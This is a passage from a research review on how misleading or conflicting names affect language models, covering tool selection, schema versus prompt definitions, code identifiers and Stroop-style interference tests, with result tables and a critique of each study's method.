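Generating names for a whole benchmark took just 8 to 16 seconds on one graphics processor, and this needs to be done only once per model. Three annotators with software experience preferred the PA-Tool name in about half of their judgements and the original in about a tenth. The new names can be worse, though, as when PA-Tool renamed "ShoppingAssistant" to `cart_qr_generator`. The method also relies completely on the descriptions, so if a description is wrong, the new name will repeat the mistake.

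### Names attached to the wrong descriptions

A test of interference needs familiar names that point to the wrong tools. RoTBench, which dates from 2024, includes a test of this kind. Lee and colleagues used it to see how often four small models chose the right tool when the names changed and the descriptions did not:

| Names | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
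| Original | 12.4% | 49.5% | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| With small spelling changes | 13.3% | 33.3% | 34.8% | 37.1% |
| Reversed or random | 11.4% | 28.1% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Shuffled among the tools | 21.9% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 48.6% |

All four models did better with shuffled names than with reversed or random ones, although shuffled names should be the hardest because they mislead as well as fail to inform. If the random names were a proper neutral control, interference would be negative in every model.

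Lee and colleagues suggest that shuffled names help because they still look like real tool names. Alternatively, the models may have chosen the right tool but been unable to copy its name. A few spelling changes leave a name readable, yet they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21 points. A model that reads a misspelled or reversed name may write the normal version, which the test counts as wrong. Constrained decoding would prevent those errors, so repeating the test with it would show how much of the drop comes from choosing the wrong tool. Ordinary but uninformative names such as `tool_01` would also make a better control.

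The clearest measurement comes from a different kind of model. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a network with 421 million parameters that writes no text. It reads a passage, a question and a list of options, each with a name and a description, and gives every option a score. A typical task is to send a customer's message to the billing or technical department. The researchers moved each name to another option's description in 951 artificial questions. They also fine-tuned Laya in several ways:

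| Version of Laya | Correct with original names | Correct with letters as names | Chose by description after the move | Chose by name after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 69.9% | 68.1% | 29.8% | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuned with ordinary names | 86.4% | 85.3% | 33.1% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuned with some neutral names | 85.7% | 86.8% | 41.0% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuned with some names moved | 88.0% | 87.5% | 87.2% | 6.8% |

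When letters replaced the original names, Laya had to use the descriptions, and it did about as well as it had with the original names. Its accuracy fell from 68.1 to 29.8 percent when familiar names pointed to the wrong options, an interference of 38.3 percentage points. The released model could apply the descriptions but usually followed the names when the two disagreed.

The third row raises a doubt about function masking. Training with neutral names had little effect on conflicts, and the 51.6 percent is within the range found by repeating the ordinary fine-tuning with different random seeds. Training with moved names nearly eliminated the interference. A model may need training on misleading names to learn that descriptions take priority, since training on meaningless names only covers cases where the name gives no help. But symbol tuning did make language models somewhat better at following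 flipped labels, so this result may not carry over to Hammer. Nobody seems to have tested Hammer with moved names.

Fine-tuning helped less with sets of options the model had not trained on. A version fine-tuned with both neutral and moved names still followed the name in 27.3 percent of questions with these sets, compared with 9.2 percent for sets it had trained on.

Khan and colleagues also tested how the names affected the scores. In the model fine-tuned with ordinary names, they blocked attention from each option's scoring position to its name in four of the 28 layers. On a sample of 320 questions, this cut choices by name from 67 to 16 percent and left accuracy with the original names at 90 percent. In the versions trained partly on moved names, blocking attention to the descriptions instead raised choices by name to between 56 and 58 percent. That training had evidently made the descriptions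 outweigh the names without removing the names' influence. This is good evidence that the meanings compete, at least in Laya.

Two recent tests of tool-using models come close to this design. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replaces tool names while keeping the descriptions complete, and separately adds tools whose names closely resemble the correct tool's name. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) tests changed names and more abstract descriptions separately. Neither appears to give a tool a familiar name that contradicts its description. No one seems to have published a test of that conflict on the frontier models of 2026, so it isn't known how often they would choose `check_stock` to count mugs.

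### Reading and changing a tool choice inside the model

Wu and colleagues tried to read a model's choice of tool from its activations before it wrote the call. For each tool, they gave the model two or three example requests and averaged its activations at the last prompt token to get one vector. To read the choice for a new request, they found the tool whose vector was closest to the model's activations on that request. To steer the model from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's vector from the second's and added a scaled copy of the difference to the activations.

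In tests on 210 ordered pairs of tools, steering switched eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to the target tool in 56 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1 percent of cases. Random changes of the same size switched at most three pairs.

Some of the choice of tool exists before the model selects the words of the name. In the middle layers, the researchers removed the part of the steering vector that directly raised the scores of tool names, and 92 to 100 percent of the switches remained. In the last layer, steering seems only to make the first token of the new name more likely. Steering there could not turn `get_weather` into `get_news`, because both names begin with "get".

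The tool choice read from the vector is harder to interpret, because the vector may reflect what the request is about rather than what the model has decided. A separate program that read only the request, without the tool list, identified the needed tool about as accurately as the reading from the vector did.

Wu and colleagues also built vectors with the tools' original names and tested them on lists where every name had been replaced by a synonym. In the middle layers, these vectors produced the right new name in 44 of 210 cases for Gemma 3 4B, 27 for Llama 3.1 8B and 13 for Qwen 3 4B, compared with no more than four for random vectors. Vectors rebuilt with the new names succeeded in 60 to 132 cases. The original vectors seem to carry a little information about a tool's function that is independent of its name, but most of their effect depends on the name.

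The other test shuffled readable names among the tools. In five of seven models, steering then followed the name printed beside each function rather than the name a reader would expect. This suggests most of these models had connected the new names to the functions in the list, as binding requires. But the experiment measured which way an artificial change pushed the model, and an ordinary request might give a different result.

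Parameter names matter too. The researchers supplied the name of a tool and let the model write the arguments. They then replaced parameter names such as `from` and `to` with `p1` and `p2`. The share of calls that fitted the schema fell in all three models:

| Model | Familiar parameter names | `p1`, `p2` and so on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 30% |

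Each model made only 30 calls, and many were strange because the supplied tool did not suit the request. In one case, the model was asked to set an alarm but had to write arguments for a directions tool. The drop also measures only reliance on familiar names. Swapping `from` and `to` while keeping their descriptions would test for interference.

### When the prompt and the schema give different definitions

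A company that uses a schema to collect category labels from a model might define the categories in the schema's description of the label field, in the prompt, or in both. If the definitions are in both places and someone later edits only one, the model receives two different definitions of the same label.

Lin (2026) tested this situation in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*. The idea came from practice, where a model kept assigning short keywords to a category meant for full questions. Rewriting the definition in the schema did not help, but moving the same text to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, did.

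The experiment used 48 short workplace messages, 12 in each of four categories. Messages in one category gave a conclusion and then a reason, such as "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load." The other categories were a reason followed by a conclusion, a conclusion without a reason, and a reason that leaves the conclusion unstated. The labels were the made-up words "tomil", "varek", "selmo" and "drava", so word associations could not help or hinder the model, and the conflict was between two explicit definitions.

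In the conflict condition, the system prompt had the correct definitions and the schema attached each one to a different label. Lin tested ten configurations of six models, five times each with the messages in a new order. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Model | Reasoning | No definitions | Schema only | System prompt only | Correct in prompt, wrong in schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
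| GPT-4.1 | none | 45.8 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 27.5 | 80.0 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 25.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 27.9 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 20.8 | 100 | 100 | 75.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 25.0 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 31.7 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 33.3 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 63.8 |
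| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 27.1 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | medium | 24.6 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 94.2 |

Without definitions, most models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, with GPT-4.1 the exception. In one run, it used only two of the labels and correctly labelled 21 of the 24 messages in those two categories. It had apparently distinguished two real groups of messages, and the labels it arbitrarily chose for them happened to be the correct ones.

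All the models used the schema's definitions when there were no others. When those definitions conflicted with the system prompt's, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the system prompt's answer far less often, only 7.1 percent of the time. Confusion alone would have left it near the guessing rate, which is much higher, so it was probably following the schema most of the time. GPT-5.5 could apply either set of definitions perfectly on its own, but gave the system prompt's answer only about three-quarters of the time when they conflicted. GPT-4.1's score barely changed.

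The models therefore differ in how much priority they give the schema, and this has little to do with how well they can use it. GPT-5.4 with reasoning and GPT-5.5 both scored 100 percent when the definitions were only in the schema, but wrong schema definitions affected only GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is the newer model, so greater capability did not prevent the problem.

The experimenter also chose to treat the schema's definitions as wrong. "Tomil" has no usual meaning, so the accuracy figures in the last column measure agreement with the system prompt. A developer who had updated the schema but forgotten the prompt would want the opposite answer. Lin recommends keeping only one copy of each definition. In these tests the system prompt was the safer place for it, though for most models the two locations worked about equally well.

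The test is small, so one message changes a score by about two percentage points. GPT-4.1's advantage with the system prompt over the schema is about six messages. The models were consistent when the test was repeated in a different order, but they might behave differently on other messages. The large drops for Haiku and GPT-5.5 are much harder to explain by chance. Lin did not test the reverse arrangement, with correct definitions in the schema and wrong ones in the prompt, which would show more directly how each model weighs the two.

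Using familiar labels would connect this experiment to the codebook tests. If one category were labelled "conclusion", the word's ordinary meaning could fit the prompt's definition, the schema's definition or neither. Comparing the three cases would show whether that ordinary meaning can determine which definition a model follows when two explicit definitions conflict.

Lin also added a required field in which the model had to explain its reasoning before choosing a label. When the definitions appeared only in the schema, this raised accuracy by 15 to 24 percentage points in the five configurations with room to improve. GPT-4.1 rose from 77.1 to 97.9 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 53.8 to 77.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 81.7 to 99.2 percent even with its own reasoning mode already on.

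Those gains exceed the benefit of moving the definitions to the system prompt. But Lin did not add the field when the definitions were there, so it may improve classification in general rather than make models attend more to the schema. The conflict test did not include the field either. A model that writes out its reasoning might detect the conflict between the definitions, or it might apply the wrong ones more carefully.

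## Program code: identifier names against what the program does

Here is a short Python function with a misleading name:

```python
def sort_list(items):
    result = items[0]
    for item in items:
        if item > result:
            result = item
    return result
```

The function goes through a list of numbers and keeps the largest it has found. For the list [3, 8, 5] it returns 8, although its name suggests it would return the sorted list, [3, 5, 8].

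As with a variable, renaming the function throughout the program does not change how it runs. Computer scientists call this semantics-preserving renaming, or alpha-renaming:

| Name | Output for [3, 8, 5] | Output the name suggests |
|---|---|---|
| `find_largest` | 8 | 8 |
| `func0` | 8 | None in particular |
| `sort_list` | 8 | [3, 5, 8] |

Code is a cleaner test than a codebook because renaming an identifier doesn't change the right answer, which anyone can check by running the program. If a model predicts an output of 8 under one name and [3, 5, 8] under another, the name caused the difference. Reassigning a codebook's labels does change the right answer, and the definitions may still mention the old labels.

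Some names are not safe to change, because a program may look up a function by its name as text, or another program may call the function by its old name. Shen and colleagues left such names out of their main tests and checked that their changes altered nothing else in the code.

### Face/Off

The Face/Off framework tests models on four versions of the same code, which use the original names, similar names, placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and misleading names from unrelated code. The larger models tested were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all released in 2024 or earlier.

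In the most direct test, a model read some code and chose between two descriptions. One was correct, and the other described the code that had supplied the misleading names. The last column is the drop from placeholders to misleading names, in percentage points:

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% | 28.96 |
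| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% | 25.36 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% | 19.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% | 22.87 |

Three of the models did about as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could tell what the code did without informative names. Misleading names still made them choose the wrong description more than a fifth of the time. This is strong evidence that the names biased the answers towards the wrong meaning.

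Misleading names also hurt code search, where a model ranks pieces of code by how well they match a written query. A search scores 100 if the right code comes first, 50 if it comes second, and so on. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 averaged 91.48 with the original names, 72.15 with placeholders and 47.21 with misleading names.

In a third task, the models completed a partly written function. The completed functions passed their tests 10 to 32 percentage points less often with misleading names than with placeholders. One function originally calculated how far a set of numbers lies from its average. When the researchers renamed it `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote code that counted even and odd numbers.

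That answer is more reasonable than it sounds because the model had only the beginning of the function, and the missing part would have shown what the function was for. The existing lines calculated an average, which has nothing to do with counting even numbers, but a name is often the best clue to what a programmer intends to write next. The choice between two descriptions is better evidence because the model had the whole function.

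The results for summaries are harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues scored each summary by how much wording it shared with a reference, and all the models did worst with misleading names. But GPT-3.5-turbo scored 15.04 on code with all its words and symbols shuffled, slightly above its 14.97 on intact code with placeholder names. Summaries evidently earn points for mentioning the right topic even when the model cannot have followed the program.

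### Attempted remedies and a case where names matter less

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt to reduce the effect on summaries. One included worked examples with altered names. The other warned the model that the names might have been changed and told it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Scores for misleadingly named code often improved, but no prompt raised them to the level of scores for code with its original names.

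Face/Off also trained smaller models on code with placeholder names. This raised CodeT5's score on misleadingly named code from 11.69 to 14.95, but lowered its score on code with the original names from 22.64 to 20.85. Face/Off did not train models on misleading names, which nearly eliminated interference in Laya, the option-scoring model. Training on neutral names helped Laya little. The problem may therefore have persisted in Face/Off partly because of the remedies it tried.

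A separate test asked models what type of value a variable held, such as a number or a list. The researchers chose 317 variables whose type was clear from the surrounding code. For example, `total = []` creates a list, even though "total" suggests a number. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by at most about three points, and no difference from the original names was statistically significant.

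Names therefore seem to matter less when the answer is easy to find in the code. However, this test changed only one name at a time and left the others as clues, while the main tests changed all eligible names. Either difference could explain the smaller effect.

### Predicting what a program will output

Names should not matter at all when a model has to predict a program's output, because the code and the input determine the answer. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested this on 37 Python classes from ClassEval, a collection of realistic code, and 96 solutions to programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Their misleading names implied the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over five attempts:

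| Model | ClassEval: original | ClassEval: placeholders | ClassEval: misleading | LiveCodeBench: original | LiveCodeBench: placeholders | LiveCodeBench: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 82.9 | 75.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 83.7 | 99.3 | 94.5 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 88.8 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 65.3 | 75.5 |

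Models usually scored lower without the original names, but misleading names were no worse than placeholders overall. Scores with misleading names were lower than with placeholders in four of the eight comparisons and higher in the other four. Unlike Face/Off, these results show no overall sign of interference. The models were prompted to work through the program step by step, which may have kept their attention on the code.

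On LiveCodeBench, the most harmful names were strings of nearly identical characters, which lowered Llama 4 Maverick's score to 56.4 percent. These names have no familiar meaning to interfere, but they probably make it harder to track which variable holds which value, a problem of binding.

Part of the loss may also come from models recalling fewer memorized answers when the names change. When Le, Pham and colleagues gave the programs new inputs, models sometimes answered with the output for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick did this nine times with the original names and three times with misleading ones. The original names apparently helped it recall published answers, so a high score with those names may overstate how well a model follows the code.

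Memory may also explain why a newer model, GPT-5.2, became much less accurate when names in code were changed. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced the names in short Python functions with common names from other projects, which were out of place but not deliberately misleading. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24 to 75.75 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 99.24 to 98.37 percent.

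GPT-5.2's drop is weak evidence that it relies heavily on names, because other changes had almost the same effect. Its accuracy was 76.40 percent on equivalent rewrites of the code and 79.61 percent on changed inputs. A more detailed prompt lowered its accuracy to 76.17 percent even with the original functions and inputs. The model may have done unusually well on the exact published test because it had seen that test in training. Gemini's result is more informative about names, because it shows that a leading model of late 2025 could follow short programs with unhelpful names.

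### Conflicts between comments and code

Small models do much worse when they have to give the output directly. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python functions for *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* and made two conflicting versions of each. One changed a word in a name or comment, such as "even" to "odd", and the other changed the code. Across four models with seven or eight billion parameters, accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points when the name or comment conflicted with the code. Depending on the model and the kind of conflict, up to 49 percent of answers followed the misleading name or comment.

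The researchers chose the functions in a way that exaggerates the drop. They kept a conflicting pair only if at least one of the four models answered the matching version correctly and was misled by the other. This rule alone guarantees that the conflict turned a right answer into a wrong one in at least a quarter of cases. The study is good evidence that such errors occur, but it doesn't show how common they are.

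The models also wrote tests for the functions, each stating the output a given input should produce. Between 18 and 42 percent of these statements followed the misleading name or comment. Abdelsalam and colleagues scored them as wrong because they did not match what the code did. But a test is supposed to catch code that does not do what the programmer intended. If a function called `is_even` returns true for odd numbers, a test based on its name will fail and reveal the bug. Up to 15 percent of the statements used inputs for which the code gives the same output that the name or comment implies, so they would miss the problem whichever was right.

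Abdelsalam and colleagues then used activation patching to find where the conflict affected the models. Copying the activations of the changed word in about the second layer, or those of the last token near the end of the network, restored nearly all of the difference between the matching and conflicting versions. Both results are expected, since patching so early or so late is close to swapping the word or the answer itself.

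In the middle layers, part of the effect came from a few tokens that were identical in both versions. In a function with "odd" in its comment but code that checked for even numbers, one of these tokens was the `0` in the check, so the comment had changed how the model represented part of the code. These tokens typically restored about half of the difference, although the researchers counted only those that restored at least 30 percent. The finding fits the view that the two meanings compete, but it does not show whether the model also retained a correct representation of the code.

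### Swapping the names of built-in functions

An earlier experiment is closer to the glossary prompts. It swaps the names of two built-in Python functions, such as `len`, which returns the length of something, and `print`, which displays a value. After the line `len, print = print, len`, a programmer has to write `len(print(x))` instead of `print(len(x))` to display the length of `x`. Unlike renaming, this swap gives familiar names new meanings, as a glossary does.

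In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put swaps like this before 1,000 functions from public Python projects. They measured whether each model gave a higher probability to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, or to the corrected version. Every model preferred the wrong version, and larger models in the GPT-3 and OPT families tended to prefer it more strongly.

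Chat models did slightly better when they saw both versions and had to choose. Anthropic's models of the time chose correctly in 10 to 18 percent of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in fewer than 4 percent. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, so the familiar usage strongly influenced the models' choices.

These models are more than three years old, and none of the newer studies repeats the test on current models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also had no neutral control, such as made-up names for `len` and `print`, so their experiment does not show how much of the failure came from the familiar names.

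### Misleading names in obfuscated code

Software companies sometimes discourage copying by obfuscating their code, which means making it hard to read without changing what it does. Malware writers obfuscate theirs to hide its purpose. Renaming identifiers is one of the simplest methods.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared seven small models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the output of the same 20 functions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models' figures are averages over many prompts, some of which limited how much they could reason:

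| Group | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |

The other four models got fewer than 14 percent right in all three conditions, too few to show much about the effect of names. The three in the table lost 10 to 12 points when misleading names replaced meaningless ones, while the students as a whole lost less than one. Most of the strongest model's loss came from JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58 to 38 percent, compared with a drop from 70 to 65 percent in Python.

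The most experienced students appear to have done better with misleading names (15 correct answers out of 27) than with meaningless ones (11 out of 25). Le, Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that these students relied more on the structure of the code, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

Misleading names did not consistently make the models more confident in their mistakes. In a larger set of 50 problems without human participants, the models' average confidence in wrong answers was lower with misleading names than with meaningless ones on 26 problems and higher on 24.

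A more capable model can describe code correctly and still keep a wrong name in it. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn obfuscated JavaScript back into readable code. Some of the names had been wrong before the obfuscation, and the model usually kept them, often beside a comment that correctly described what the code did. When the code was readable from the start, the model corrected wrong names.

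The model therefore seems to have understood the code but kept the names anyway. This may be a reasonable reading of the task, since restoring a program could include restoring its original names, even bad ones. Asking the model to check the names made no difference, but asking it to write a new version of the program mostly fixed them. The study covers only two programs, with a few attempts per condition, and Guzmán Lorenzo was the only judge of the comments and knew which names were wrong.

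### When it is reasonable to trust a name

Names in real code are usually informative, so Shen and colleagues do not argue that models should ignore them. A clear name is good evidence of what code does when a reader is unsure.

How far to trust it depends on how well the reader understands code. Suppose that 1 percent of functions have misleading names and that a model misreads 3 percent of functions, independently of their names. When the name and the model's reading disagree, one of them is usually wrong:

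- the name is wrong and the reading is right in 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0097 of all functions
- the name is right and the reading is wrong in 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297 of all functions

The name is therefore about three times as likely to be right as the model's own reading of the code, so the model should trust the name. If the model misread only 0.1 percent of functions, the two figures would be 0.00999 and 0.00099, and its reading would be about ten times as likely to be right as the name. A model that often misreads code can therefore reasonably rely on names in some cases where a more accurate model should not.

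This may explain some of the small models' errors, but it fits the Face/Off results less well. GPT-4o-mini rarely misread code with placeholder names, yet misleading names led it to the wrong description nearly a quarter of the time. Warning a model that the names may be wrong should also make it discount them heavily, but such warnings only partly helped with summaries. A model that can run code could more simply test a function like `sort_list` on [3, 8, 5] and see that it returns 8.

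## Whether interference in models resembles interference in people

In the obfuscated-code experiment, misleading names lowered the scores of three small models by 10 to 12 percentage points and the students' scores by less than one. How much such a comparison can show about how models and people process names depends on what it borrows from psychology.

Researchers studying models can most safely borrow psychology's method of comparing conflicting words with neutral ones, which isolates interference whatever its cause. Psychology can also suggest predictions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes evidence that children who cannot yet read show little Stroop interference, and that this interference grows as reading becomes automatic. A model might likewise show more interference from associations it has had more training on. The claim that the same mechanism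 causes interference in people and models needs much more evidence, because two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons.

### Practice and attention in the Stroop task

*On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) proposes a mechanism precise enough to compare with a language model. It describes a small neural network with one pathway for ink colour and another for the printed word, both leading to the same two responses, "red" and "green". Two more units represent the task, one for each pathway, and switching one on makes its pathway more responsive.

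The network was trained on words about ten times as often as on colours, because people have more practice at reading words than at naming colours. This extra training gave the word pathway stronger connections. None of the training examples paired a word with a conflicting colour.

Attention works through the shape of the function that turns a unit's input x into its activation:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

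The curve is steep near x = 0 and flat far from it. Units in the middle of each pathway start at about −4, where extra input has little effect, and the task unit raises them to 0, where it has the most. After training, the connection into the middle of the pathway had a strength of 2.63 for a word and 2.20 for a colour, which gives these activations:

| Input to the pathway | Task unit off | Task unit on |
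|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Colour | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Word | 0.20 | 0.93 |

When the task is to name the colour, the colour unit reaches an activation of 0.90, but the unattended word reaches 0.20 and sends some activation to the wrong response. This slows the right response but usually doesn't replace it. When the task is to read the word, the unattended colour reaches only 0.14 and passes through weaker connections, so it has almost no effect.

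A simpler explanation is that words interfere because people read them faster than they name colours. If so, the colour should interfere with reading if it is shown early enough. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the colour appeared up to 400 milliseconds before the word and still did not interfere with reading it.

An experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar comes closer to redefining a word. People learned to use colour words as names for arbitrary shapes, such as "green" for a particular shape. After a day of practice, the colour of a shape interfered with naming it, but the shape's name did not interfere with naming its colour. After 20 days, the pattern had reversed. The direction of interference therefore depended on how well people had practised naming the shapes.

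### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

In a language model, pretraining could act like practice, strengthening the association between "doctor" and "hospital". An instruction to use the glossary could act like the task unit. The two answers would then compete in the output probabilities, and "hospital" would still have some influence even when the model answered "forest", as Wang found.

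However, a glossary not only indicates which source to use, as a task unit does, but also supplies a meaning that the model has to bind to the word. The ordinary Stroop task has no such step, because people already know the names of the ink colours. People did have to learn the shape names, but that took 288 trials, whereas a glossary gives a new meaning in one sentence.

Cohen and colleagues' network has separate pathways for words and colours, with attention set by hand, whereas in a text prompt the colour is itself a word and passes through the same layers as the competing word and the instruction. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, argue that transformers lack executive control, the ability to direct attention when responses conflict. But a network may perform a function without having a separate part for it, and experiments show that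 some attention heads can shift a model's answer between one drawn from memory and one drawn from the prompt.

A language model also has no direct equivalent of a response time. People doing a Stroop task usually give the right answer but take longer when the word and ink color conflict, while a standard transformer does a fixed amount of processing for each token in a given context. Accuracy can miss a small effect that response times would detect, so probabilities are a better substitute. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses them to test 13 models that take images as well as text. Probabilities can't be converted to milliseconds, though, so researchers can compare the pattern of results across conditions between people and models, but not the size of the effect.

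A good fit to the 1990 network would also be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* explains that researchers have applied the network to a wide range of phenomena by changing its labels.

### Stroop tests written as text

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open models a text version of the Stroop task, in which a written colour label replaced the ink. The models had to give the label and ignore the word. They worked through trial sequences from an earlier human study, which supplied the comparison:

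| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when word and colour matched | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Correct when they conflicted | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Answered with the word when they conflicted | 4.2% | 37.6% |

Conflict lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points in people and 37.1 in models. Both groups often made the same kind of mistake. On conflict trials, the word itself accounted for about 56 percent of people's errors and 84 percent of the models' errors.

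The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters were closer to people. They answered with the word 8.9 points more often than people did, though only four of the nine exceeded the human rate. They lost 4.3 points more accuracy than people did, with an interval from 3.1 points less to 14.2 points more. Larger models may therefore differ much less from people, but nine models are too few to be sure, and an analysis of all the models found no reliable relationship between size and interference.

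Some models may have misunderstood the task. Fifty-one of the 54 did better than chance when the word and colour matched, but a model that always answers with the word would too. No people took the text version, so differences between the two tests may also affect the measured gap between people and models. The original test had time limits, and people would probably make fewer mistakes without them, so the real gap could be larger.

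If models had a general difficulty suppressing habitual responses, they should also do badly on related tasks. One task was to report the direction of a central arrow and ignore its neighbours. Conflicting arrows raised errors by 12.5 points in models and 5.9 in people, but the difference was not reliable. Another was to respond to one colour word and not to others. People responded to the other words 21.4 percent of the time, while the nine largest models never did. Hou and colleagues conclude that the differences between models and people need not share one cause.

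Patel and colleagues found that models did worse on the colour Stroop task as the list of words grew longer. Conflict may explain this, but the models may also have matched words to the wrong colours. Testing them on a neutral list of the same length would help separate these explanations, because matching errors would affect performance on that list too.

The news release for the published study, *AI fails classic attention test*, describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognising the Stroop task from an image of ten conflicting words but naming only seven colours correctly. However, the researchers gave the model no instructions in this example, and the conversation took place in January 2025, several model generations ago.

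### Coloured words in images

Models that take images can be tested with real colours. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, made 100 images by printing ten colour words in each of ten colours. They showed the images to six models that write answers and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" When the word and the ink colour differed, LLaVA named only the ink colour in 54.4 percent of its answers, InstructBLIP did so in 28.9 percent, and Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour.

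Those figures are hard to interpret because the question is ambiguous. If the image shows "RED" in blue letters, the question could refer to the colour of the letters or the colour the word names. Teker and colleagues made the wording ambiguous on purpose, but counted only answers that included the ink colour as correct. An answer of "red" might therefore reflect a different reading of the question.

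They tested clearer questions on Qwen2-VL-7B, and across nine wordings it named the ink color between 24 and 97 percent of the time. They attribute the higher scores to more specific wording, but this explains the results poorly, since asking for the color of the letters gave 97 percent and asking for the *ink* color of the letters gave 37 percent. In a separate comparison, telling the model to ignore the written word gave 31.1 percent, while a shorter question without that instruction gave 60.0 percent. The model could clearly identify the colors, so much of the failure came from how it handled the request.

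The researchers also tested CLIP, which scores how well captions match an image rather than writing answers. When the word and its ink colour conflicted, CLIP chose the right caption for the word 97.8 percent of the time and the right caption for the ink colour 20.0 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the colour words with scrambled ones, it chose the ink colour about 78 percent of the time, which suggests that the words' meanings caused the interference.

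In a further control, the researchers printed the nonsense word "zarp" in each colour and added "zarp" to the list of possible colours. CLIP chose "zarp" every time. The word has no familiar meaning, so CLIP must have been matching the printed letters to the same letters in the caption. CLIP could not make this mistake with the scrambled words, because no caption contained the printed text. Interference in CLIP may therefore have little to do with what colour words mean.

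CLIP represented written words about twice as strongly as ink colours. Changing the representation of one word into another moved the image closer to the intended caption in every case, but the equivalent change for ink did so in only 36.7 percent of cases. This resembles the stronger word pathway in the 1990 network, but the experiment did not test whether extra training on words caused the difference.

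### Associations between categories

Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, adapted a different test from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into paired categories. If the word is "salary", the choice might be between "male or career" and "female or family". In the conflicting version, the pairs would be "female or career" and "male or family". The right answer is always the pair containing "career", but a stereotype linking men with careers may make the second version harder.

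Each model sorted 80 words under both pairings in two subject areas. Some models refuse questions about gender, and counting refusals as mistakes could create false evidence of interference. Suppose a model gets all 80 words right with the usual pairing, then refuses eight with the conflicting pairing and gets the other 72 right. Its accuracy would appear to fall from 100% to 90%, although every answer it gave was correct.

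The researchers therefore estimated the chance of a valid answer first, then compared accuracy among valid answers only. The table shows the estimated drop in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals:

| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 (2.6 to 17.3) | 2.0 (0.3 to 5.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 (0.2 to 4.9) | 0.2 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
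| GPT-5 | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.7) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.7) |

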